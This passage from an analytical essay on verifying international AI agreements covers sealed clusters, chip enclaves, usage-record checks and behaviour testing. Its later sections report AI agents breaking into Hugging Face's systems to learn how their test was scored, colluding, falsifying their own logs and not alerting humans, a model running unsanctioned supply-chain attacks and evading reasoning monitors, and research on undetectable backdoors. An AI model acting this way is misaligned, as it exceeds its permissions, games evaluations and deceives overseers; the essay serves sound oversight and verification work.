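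Model size is another obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so a model with a trillion weights would need 25 such chips just to hold it. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's protection for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time in 2024. Trask and colleagues still describe clusters of many protected chips as their next step. They no longer regard speed as the main difficulty; legal agreements and code review took more effort.

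### Sealed clusters and zero-knowledge proofs

In a sealed cluster, the two sides guard the computers physically instead of relying on protection inside the chips. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors supply, secure and operate the computers, so they know the test really ran, while the owner controls the area around them. The owner's guards would block cables and radio signals, search people as they leave and check that only the agreed information gets out. A guard might take a bribe, but the owner already runs that risk in its own data centres. Cankaya would also repeat the computation on several different systems and wipe their memory afterwards.

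The chips in a sealed cluster need no enclaves, so the cluster could test any model that fits on its computers. Baker and colleagues assume elsewhere that an H100 costs $30,000, so the 25 chips for a trillion-weight model would cost $750,000. The two sides would also have to pay for the building, the guards and probably more chips for speed. This rough estimate suggests that money is not the main obstacle. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building such clusters as an open task. They also note that if a model runs on another make of chip, either its owner would have to convert the code or the inspectors would have to use chips that they suspect of containing hidden functions.

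A talk titled *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining the two approaches. Protection inside the chips would extend to a whole data centre, and outsiders could check its access controls and tamper-evident cameras.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights stay on the owner's computers. The owner runs the model on the questions and produces a mathematical proof that a model with the declared fingerprint gave the answers. The inspectors can check the proof on their own computers without seeing the weights, and neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer or a guard.

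Schnabl and colleagues describe one such method as "orders of magnitude slower". If it were a thousand times slower, a test that normally takes an hour would take six weeks. The owner also has to see the test questions in order to run the model. It has already declared the model's fingerprint, so it can't change the model for this test, but it can train its next model on the questions. A zero-knowledge proof is therefore better suited to questions that inspectors can easily replace than to a secret test on biological weapons.

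| Method | Cost | Model size | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area in a chip | Under 5% more computing on an H100, according to Nvidia; about 48 times the price of an ordinary AI chip in the trial by Schnabl and colleagues | In both trials, a model that fits on one machine | The chip's design, and that its manufacturer and the computer's operator don't collude |
| Sealed cluster | Dedicated chips, a building and guards | Depends on the number of chips | Their own guards, and computers without hidden functions |
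| Zero-knowledge proof | Orders of magnitude slower | Limited by the time a proof takes | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

### Whether protected chips can withstand a state

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves depend on the assumption that the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip will not work together against the user. That assumption is reasonable for a business renting a server but much less so under a treaty, because the government under inspection may have power over both companies. The Gemini trial used technology from Google, Intel and Nvidia, which are all American. Chinese inspectors would have to assume that Washington could compel all three to cooperate, and American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese model on Huawei chips.

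A successful attack could harm either side. If the inspected state extracted the signing key from a single chip, it could sign a "pass" for a test that never took place. The model's owner mainly fears theft, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that stealing a powerful model may require compromising only one device.

The security record of such hardware is discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

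A testing site needs perhaps a few dozen secure chips, which two governments could afford to design, inspect and replace. It would cost far more to give inspectors proof of which model is running on every machine that serves customers. Secure testing will therefore probably arrive well before a secure way to confirm that all the copies in use match the tested model.

Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive material, he proposes that the owner's hardware produce only fingerprints of the data during normal work. The owner would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where a machine would check it against the fingerprints and run the tests. This seems the most plausible arrangement between rivals, although inspectors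 would still have to trust the hardware that produced the fingerprints.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on machines with chips from different manufacturers makes a false result harder to produce, since an attacker would have to compromise all of them. But this also puts the weights in several places, and one compromised machine is enough to leak them. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two security processors in the same device, one made by each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a secret weakness in one processor would not be enough to defeat it. The two blocs would still need an enclosure that both trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

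### Tests that need judgement

A fixed program works well for questions with fixed answers. Measuring a model's full ability is more like research, because testers see an attempt fail, find out why, and change the instructions, the tools or the training. A program in a sealed cluster can do all of this, including further training, with its own copy of the weights, as long as that copy stays inside. But someone has to see enough of what happened to decide what to try next.

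Trask and colleagues let the owner supply a mock model beforehand so that evaluators can find errors in their software, but evaluators can't use it to learn how the real model will respond.

Baker and colleagues describe human auditors who design new tests as they go. The program could limit how much intermediate information the auditors receive, but that would make it harder for them to work out why a test failed. The auditors would also remember what they saw, whereas an AI system could do the same work and have its memory erased afterwards. Scher and Thiergart imagine the two sides jointly building such an "evaluations bot". It would have to be good at eliciting a model's abilities and hard to manipulate, and each side would have to be convinced that the other had not trained the bot to favour its own side. Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI systems would be capable and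 reliable enough to do this.

### What the results reveal

A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit, and a score out of 500 reveals about nine. A thousand pass-or-fail tests reveal at most 125 bytes, while the weights of a trillion-weight model take up two terabytes, so even a malicious test program could not smuggle out a useful part of the model through its results. Baker and colleagues add that the approved program could let the test run the model but not read individual weights.

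Full answers reveal much more. If each of the 500 answers is a thousand characters long, they total half a megabyte, only a four-millionth of the size of the weights. But a rival could study them to learn how the model solves problems, and an answer about weapons could be dangerous in itself. In the Gemini trial, AVERI staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so they saw about as much as they would have through ordinary query access, with the advantage that Google did not see their questions.

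A bare score can be sensitive too, because a rival could learn from it how good a state's best model is at hacking, for example. Reporting only "pass" hides this, but then inspectors can't tell whether the model scored 5% or 49%, and a score near the limit is a reason to test further. The two sides could agree on three possible results instead of two (well below the limit, close to it, and above it), which would still reveal less than two bits of information.

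### Which forms of contact become unnecessary

If these methods can be made secure, inspectors never need to take a copy of the model to test it, because they could do anything with a copy inside a sealed cluster that they could do with their own. They also don't need direct access to the model's internals for any test they can write down in advance, even one that retrains the model or measures its internal computations. For tests with fixed questions, inspectors don't have to see the answers, so they can learn less about the model than they would through query access.

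They still need the fingerprint, and the weights have to enter a machine that the owner doesn't control alone, except with a zero-knowledge proof. Human access to the model's internals is also still useful when a score is close to the limit and nobody knows in advance which experiment would settle the question. For the largest models, all of this is still a design, because the Gemini trial, the most advanced so far, used a model small enough to run on one chip.

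## Bans on uses: evidence from deployment

A use ban forbids using a model for a certain purpose, and the model's weights seldom reveal what it was used for. A bank and a thief can use the same model to find flaws in the bank's software. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that the requests and answers may be identical in the two cases. The cases then differ only in who asked, with whose permission, and what they did with the answer. An inspector with the weights could confirm that the model can find such flaws, but a use ban doesn't prohibit that ability.

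According to the same study, AI deployment is generally harder to regulate than development. People use models in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and records of use contain more private and secret material than records of training. Even a small amount of use may do serious harm, so inspectors might have to examine a large share of all use.

### Three bans and the evidence of a breach

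The following clauses are examples.

- Nuclear launch: "No party shall allow an AI system to order or carry out the launch of a nuclear weapon."
- Autonomous weapons: "No party shall use a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision."
- Mass surveillance: "No party shall use AI to monitor the private communications of people whom it does not individually suspect of a crime."

The nuclear clause resembles a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to any inspections. Under such a clause, an AI system could lawfully watch radar and satellite data for incoming missiles, but it would violate the clause if its output went straight to the launch controls.

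To tell these cases apart, inspectors would need to see the connections between the warning system and the launch network, and the written procedures that specify who must approve an order. They would also want to question officers who have practised those procedures. The armed forces hold all this evidence and guard it more closely than almost anything else. The model itself hardly matters, because if the AI system has no connection to the launch controls, inspectors do not need to know which model it runs.

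The case is harder when an officer formally makes the decision but has two minutes to do so and has followed the machine's advice in every exercise. Inspectors might learn this from exercise logs and testimony, but they would not learn it from the weights.

Under the weapons clause, a drone could use an image-recognition model to point out a possible target to its operator. Using the same model to attack without the operator's approval would violate the clause. The best evidence would be a record of what the sensors detected, what the software recommended, and whether a person approved the attack before the weapon fired. The armed forces hold these records, along with the orders given to operators. The manufacturer has the control software that connects target recognition to the trigger, and enemy forces may have recovered the drone's wreckage.

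Surveillance leaves evidence in more places. Suppose a security agency uses a language model to summarise people's private messages. A single message in the logs would be little evidence of a banned use, since police with a warrant could submit the same message. Inspectors would need to know how many people's messages the system processed and on what legal authority. The agency holds the prompts, outputs and warrants, but telephone companies know which of their networks supply the agency with data, and a cloud company may run the model.

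Many people would know about a surveillance programme of that size, and one of them might talk. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, with protections such as asylum, in less than a year. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of such testimony depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Connecting an AI system to launch controls might take only a handful of engineers and officers, so testimony may be less likely to reveal it.

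### Models trained for a forbidden purpose

The model can be evidence if its owner trained it specifically for the forbidden use. A military might train a model on thousands of recordings of past strikes, each labelled with the moment to fire. Inspectors who found this data would have good reason to suspect an autonomous weapon. A test in a sealed cluster could then show whether the model issues a firing command without waiting for approval.

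Even this evidence could be ambiguous, because the same recordings could train a system that only advises a human operator. To judge the system's purpose, inspectors would still have to see how the weapon uses the model's output. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict specialised military models by limiting training on weapons data. But they acknowledge that small-scale AI is often enough for a narrow military task, so inspectors watching for large training runs could easily miss it.

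### The purpose test for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of a ban based on purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine into bombs violates the treaty.

Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also limits quantities they can measure. Its strictest rules cover listed chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Chlorine, which has many civilian uses, is not listed. Negotiators on AI could make a similar distinction by banning models trained only to choose people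 to attack, while judging general-purpose models by their use.

The test of quantity is harder to apply to AI. If a factory needs one tonne of a chemical and has ten, its operator must explain the other nine. But a single copy of a model's weights can be used for any number of requests, lawful or not, and its owner can easily make more copies. Computing time is a closer equivalent to the quantity of a chemical, but measuring it helps only with uses that need a lot of computing.

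When an army uses chlorine as a weapon, investigators look for evidence at the scene. In 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Its evidence included chemical samples, the gas cylinders and witness accounts. An attack by an autonomous weapon would also leave wreckage and witnesses, but investigators would need records to establish whether a person had approved the strike, because the damage would look the same either way.

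### How a sealed cluster checks usage records

Inspectors could confirm that usage records are genuine by repeating a random sample of the model's work, as both *Verification for International AI Governance* and Baker et al. describe. Such a check could go as follows.

1. The operator saves each request and answer, together with the model's fingerprint and the random choices the program made. It gives inspectors a fingerprint of each record.
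2. Inspectors pick a random sample of these fingerprints. By then the operator can no longer change the records behind them unnoticed.
3. The operator brings the matching records and the declared model to a sealed cluster.
4. The cluster confirms that the records match their fingerprints, runs the model on the same requests, and compares the new answers with the saved ones.
5. Another program searches the records for forbidden uses, and the cluster reports only the agreed result.

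In the fourth step, a machine uses the weights, but nobody reads them. A match shows that the declared model gives the recorded answer to the recorded request, but not why someone made the request. The program in the fifth step therefore also needs information about the user and any legal authority for the use.

Baker and colleagues warn that an operator's code might switch to a safer model whenever a request concerns safety, so inspectors have to examine the code as well as the answers. An operator could also claim to have run the same job more often than it did, which would leave chip time for undeclared work. Inspectors could limit this by allowing few duplicate records. A user could disguise a request, for instance by encoding it as something harmless. Repeating the computation would then confirm only that the model processed the disguised text.

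Random sampling is much better at finding common violations than rare ones. Checking 3,200 records would probably expose an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, but it would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a forbidden use that appears in one record in a million. If just one of a million records showed a forbidden use, inspectors would have to examine 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

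It therefore makes sense to search every record for forbidden uses and repeat the computation only for a sample. A text classifier can be much smaller than the model it checks, and one a hundredth of the size could process the same text with about a hundredth of the computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest running such classifiers on the operator's own machines and repeating some of their work elsewhere to confirm the results. But an operator that switched off the classifier for one request in a million would probably escape that check too. A full search in the sealed cluster would avoid this problem, but the operator would have to bring every record there.

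### Deleted, private and classified records

If an operator deletes a record, inspectors still hold its fingerprint. With the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the operator must keep the data behind the fingerprints for as long as the agreement requires, along with the encryption keys if the data centre encrypts its internal traffic. A treaty could make failure to produce a record a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the missing record contained.

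A random check would probably miss a single deletion among a million records, but inspectors have a better chance if they know when to look. If an attack took place at 14:05, they could demand every record from that hour, and the operator would have to explain any gaps. This works only if the system was at a monitored site.

Keeping the data is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that a month's storage adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. The greater difficulty is privacy, since the records may include medical details or business secrets, and some AI companies already promise certain customers that they will store nothing. The paper describes several ways to reduce the amount of data that AI companies hold:

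- Customers who use little data could simply state that their use complies.
- Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request.
- Operators could delete records after a short period, perhaps days, if inspectors find no discrepancies.
- Inspectors could choose a random sample from the fingerprints, and operators would keep only the records in that sample.

These options suit rules on large-scale computing much better than they suit use bans. Exempting small customers makes sense if a large violation would require an impractical number of them to conspire, but one small customer could break a use ban alone. If large customers kept their own records, a security agency suspected of mass surveillance would control the evidence against it. A complaint about an attack or a surveillance programme may also arrive months after the event, when a company that stores data for a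 few days would already have deleted the records. A use ban would probably require longer storage, with the records encrypted and kept in the customer's own country.

This problem is worse for classified systems, because the records could reveal military plans or intelligence sources. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes letting the state hand over fingerprints immediately but the records only after an agreed period, when they might be less sensitive. A delay of years would be too long to stop a violation in progress, but the prospect of discovery might still deter one. According to the study, a military could also, in principle, prove that it follows a rule without revealing anything else about its activities, including where its computers are.

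### Uses that need few chips

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing that the computer exists. A forbidden use may need only one copy of a model and a few chips, which are much easier to hide than a large training run. Advising a commander on a nuclear launch could take a single request to a model, and a drone can run a model on the chip it carries.

Mass surveillance of text takes little computation. If 100 million people each send fifty messages a day, with an average length of 20 tokens, they produce 10^11 tokens a day. A model with 8 billion weights performs about two operations per weight for each token, so reading them all would take 1.6×10^21 operations a day. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5×10^19 operations a day, so 46 of them could read every message. Analysing speech and video would take far more computation.

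At the example site with 10,000 chips, this work would use about 0.2% of the chips' peak capacity. Under the most favourable assumptions, power readings there leave 5.9% unexplained, about thirty times as much. The state could also put the 46 chips in an ordinary office building.

Baker and colleagues expect most of their verification methods to fail at this scale. Small jobs fall within the margin of error of power meters and involve too few people for whistleblowers to be reliable. The researchers think only security features inside the chips, or devices that record the traffic between chips, might reveal every use of an advanced model. Either method would have to cover every chip that could run the model.

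### Confining weights to monitored data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can check how people use a model only if they know about every running copy and can oversee each one. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a few others, and to monitor those sites closely. They rate this as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop.

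Someone who wanted to use a confined model for a forbidden purpose would have to send requests to a monitored site. Each request would leave a record that inspectors could check, though confinement would not prevent the use itself.

The size of the weights file makes it slow to smuggle out in the site's text output. At the rate estimated earlier for customer inference, the example site would send out about two megabytes of text per second. Sending out the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would therefore use its entire text output for nearly twelve days. If the operator could hide the weights in 1% of the text, the transfer would take more than three years, although compressing the file would shorten this. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would also remove some hiding places by rewriting unused parts of the network addressing data and evening out the timing of messages.

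A person could get the weights out much faster by carrying out a disk. Data centres already try to prevent theft by outsiders and disloyal employees, but here the thief may be the state that controls the building and its guards. Scher and Thiergart therefore require security that works even against the operator, probably with continuous monitoring. Foreign inspectors would need a lasting presence at the site. To make this access more acceptable, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. However, armed forces that wanted to use a confined model would still have to send their secrets to a monitored building.

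Other ways to track copies seem harder. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them, but those chips might not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run one essential part of the model at a central site, so that no other computer could produce an answer without it. Governments could also restrict nearly all AI chips to approved models. Scher and Thiergart think this might be feasible, though very difficult, for models that need more than 64 advanced chips, but probably infeasible for models that run on consumer hardware.

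Confining a few of the most capable models seems worthwhile if it starts before anyone has copied them elsewhere. It would do much less to enforce the three sample bans. An 8-billion-weight model for reading messages fits on a gaming graphics card, and anyone can already download models of that size. An autonomous weapon may need only a small model that recognises people and vehicles. Even successful confinement would not show inspectors whether any AI system is connected to the launch controls, which is the most important question under the nuclear clause.

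### Weapons that carry their own model

Bans on uses are hardest to verify for weapons and other mobile devices. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led by researchers at Oxford, rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. By its estimate, the same effort would make rules on data centres verifiable. The main reason for the difference is that states need to keep weapon designs secret, since an adversary could use almost any detail to find a way to defeat the weapon.

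| What the state would prove | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot fire the weapon | An inspection of the hardware | The inspection reveals the design, and a remote computer could send the firing signal instead |
| The device is too weak for full autonomy | Limits on its processor, memory or power supply | Inspectors learn sensitive details about its performance |
| The device contains an approved model | A fingerprint that the device computes from its weights | The owner can change the software after the inspection, and suitable secure hardware does not yet exist |
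| The military used the device lawfully | Rules enforced by the chip, or records of each attack | The checks may interfere with the weapon or reveal how the military operates |

Relying on a remote computer would at least limit the weapon, because an enemy can jam its radio link. Software changes are harder to deal with, since militaries update software often and a new version could remove the requirement for human approval minutes after an inspection. Inspectors could also check a captured or wrecked weapon if the hardware for fingerprinting models existed and the relevant parts of the weapon survived.

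Consumer GPS receivers are a civilian precedent for chips that enforce rules. They must stop working above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles. A weapon could similarly be designed to fire only after receiving a signal of human approval, but armed forces are unlikely to accept equipment that might shut down in combat because of a fault in the approval check.

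Inspectors could use records of each attack to examine how a weapon was used, without interfering with its operation. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. In such a scheme, a control station might save the video the operator saw, the operator's approval and the command to fire, each with the exact time. It would send a digital fingerprint of the record to an outside body. If someone complained about the attack two years later, the state would bring the original record to a neutral facility, where a machine could confirm that nobody had changed it.

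A state could avoid revealing how many weapons it has by combining all the records from a day or a week into one fingerprint and sending it on a fixed schedule, whether or not any attacks took place. Storage is harder, because a device that operates alone for months might not have room for all its sensor data. The military could store the data at its own bases instead, but inspectors would then be less sure that it came from the weapon.

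This method needs little new technology and no access to the model's weights. However, a fingerprint protects a record only from later changes. A state could have a program send the approval signal in place of a human operator, and the false record would pass every later check. Inspectors would have to compare the records with operators' testimony and look for patterns that a person could hardly produce, such as one operator approving two hundred attacks in two hundred seconds.

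## Bans on behaviour: recorded acts and predictions about a model

The sample behaviour ban forbids parties to operate an AI system that enters computers without their owners' permission, even if nobody asked it to. Negotiators could mean two different things by such a ban:

- Ban on acts: "No AI system under a party's control shall enter a computer without its owner's permission."
- Ban on systems: "No party shall operate an AI system that would enter a computer without its owner's permission."

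A party violates the ban on acts only when a break-in happens, and inspectors check compliance from records of what the system did. A party could violate the ban on systems before any break-in, so inspectors have to predict what a system would do, which requires testing the model together with its safeguards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows how much records can establish. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) had broken into its systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked this to the break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July. The agents were OpenAI's, and they had been taking a test of hacking skill in a research environment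 that OpenAI thought was isolated. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, and OpenAI's records showed whose agents were responsible. Under a ban on acts, inspectors would need to prove little more than that. A government with a secret hacking programme would not have come forward as OpenAI did, so inspectors would need the right to demand usage records for the hours of an attack.

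Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

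The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to make a cheat pass. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so the two motives overlapped. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

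If a treaty punished deliberate violations more severely, the agents' written reasoning would matter. They often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One agent continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human in their reasoning, and none of them alerted one. But such evidence may become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

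The investigators did all this without the main model, which they could not run because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The table shows which questions they could answer from records and which would require more than records.

| Question | Best evidence | Does anyone need to run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI agents enter Hugging Face's systems? | Both companies' records | No |
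| Which models did the agents use? | Transcripts | No |
| Did the agents cooperate? | Their messages and files | No |
| Why did they attack? | Their written reasoning | No, though new runs could test the explanation |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Tests in new situations | Yes |
| What in the training led to this? | Training records, and experiments on versions of the model | Probably |
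| Would the usual safeguards have stopped them? | The recorded actions, replayed through the safeguards | Only to learn how the agents would react to being blocked |

The investigation's terms excluded the last three questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover whether the model would do something worse and what in its training caused the behaviour, and could take weeks or months. A ban on systems depends on the answers, unlike a ban on acts.

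### Records that agents can alter

Agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. Most transcripts also had short gaps. The investigators estimate that they saw slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

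The investigators also depended on OpenAI and its models. OpenAI extracted the data for them and could remove confidential details from their report. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. One of the model's summaries did not make clear that an agent had plainly been deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

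Inspectors under a treaty would therefore want records from equipment that the agents can't reach. The network taps described earlier would help, because they compute fingerprints from the traffic itself, regardless of what an agent writes in its transcript. The victim's records are another independent source.

Inspectors also need to know whose permission counts. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack but did not explicitly explain how they could use the internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. If a treaty clause depended on the operator's permission, such instructions would invite arguments about what the operator had allowed. If it instead required permission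 from the owner of the targeted system, a break-in without that permission would be unlawful even if unclear instructions might explain it.

### The simulated attacks of September

To check a ban on systems, inspectors would need tests like the one the Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the Institute gave models a security task in a simulation and checked whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers.

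The Institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. It later narrowed the instructions to permit attacks only on listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on other targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

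These results are good evidence that Astra, without its classifiers, sometimes attacks forbidden targets in situations like these. They don't show that it would do so in 29.2% of real security tasks, because the Institute chose the situation, and the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. They also don't show how often an attack would get past the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers.

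A test by OpenAI ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A treaty that set the maximum at 10% would forbid Astra and permit Sol if inspectors used the Institute's test, and do the reverse if they used OpenAI's.

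A model can also do well in a test because it trained on similar situations. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which behaviour tests it had built after training. In the revision, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Inspectors should also not confuse these tests with tests of ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December experiment in which the Institute, again with safeguards off, told models to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. One success is enough to show that a model can do this when asked, but predicting its behaviour requires knowing how often it would do so unasked, which this experiment does not show.

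### How many clean runs are enough

Taken literally, a ban on systems that "would" break in allows no violations. No number of tests can prove a rate of zero, so negotiators would have to set a maximum rate. If a system violates the ban in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is about 5%, so inspectors who see no violation in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if no run shows a violation, the highest rate they can't exclude at that confidence level is three divided by the number of runs.

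| Clean runs | Highest rate not excluded, at 95% confidence | Violations this would allow in a million similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | about 56 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The third row matches the size of a real trial, in which OpenAI compared Astra with Sol using a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Even if it had received none, its true rate could still have been dozens of violations per million tasks.

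Small tests also make it hard to compare models. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs behind the September percentages, but they would match 14 and 3 violations in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its result of no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, almost the same as Sol's 6.3%.

Three million runs on complicated tasks would be expensive. In the December experiment, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, three million runs would cost about $500 million and take more than five years, even with a thousand running at once. A large state could perhaps afford this for one model, but not for every new version.

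Inspectors could reduce the number of test runs by concentrating on situations that tempt a system to break the rule. Suppose only one real task in 10,000 is tempting. If the system violates the ban in at most 1% of those tasks and never in the others, its overall rate is at most one in a million. Supporting the 1% limit would take only 300 clean runs on tempting tasks. But inspectors would have to know how common the tempting situations are and be sure they had thought of them all. The Institute based its September test partly on earlier incidents, which seems a sensible place to start. It said that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent, unsolved problem.

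The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not act independently. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Testing 300 agents separately would not reveal what they might do once they can communicate. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, repeating that test provides no further evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

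### What the weights can show

The weights determine how a model responds to every possible input, apart from any random choices, so in principle inspectors could work out from them whether the model would break a ban. They can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. Instead, inspectors would have to understand the model's computations well enough to rule out a whole class of behaviour.

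Interpretability research tries to explain those computations, but so far it can explain only particular cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how a model arrived at individual answers, and gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Each explanation covers one prompt, so it is little help with prompts nobody has thought of.

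Access to a model's internals can help inspectors find an existing problem. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports deeper access, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. It also doesn't show what inspectors should conclude when a search finds nothing.

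Internals may be most useful for making behaviour tests more realistic. If researchers can find the signals inside a model that indicate it has recognised a test, they can suppress those signals and run the test again. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Inspectors could use the same method to partly correct for the weakness that the Institute reported in September. They would need a way to alter the model's computations, but they would not need to take away a copy of the model.

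None of this proves that a model will not break a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that read their written reasoning, and it called for auditing methods that do not rely on that reasoning. So even a developer with full access to its own model treats this problem as unsolved.

Some limits on checking a model's behaviour may be permanent. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A dishonest developer can make checking even harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to build a model that behaves normally unless its input carries a digital signature made with a secret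 key. Without the key, an inspector who can only send queries has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

Their other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It rests on a cryptographic assumption, and their proof covers only two simple kinds of model, not large language models. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) came closer to today's systems in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built a language model with a backdoor that inspectors cannot trigger even if they have the weights. An inspector might notice an odd piece of circuitry but could not find out what it does.

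Training records may help when inspecting the weights does not. In the construction for simple models, a cheating developer uses the normal training method and genuine data, and manipulates only the random numbers. Inspectors could supply those numbers and have a machine repeat parts of the training to confirm that the developer used them. This would block that trick, but not a backdoor trained into the model with specially written data. Inspectors would have to search the training data for that kind of backdoor.

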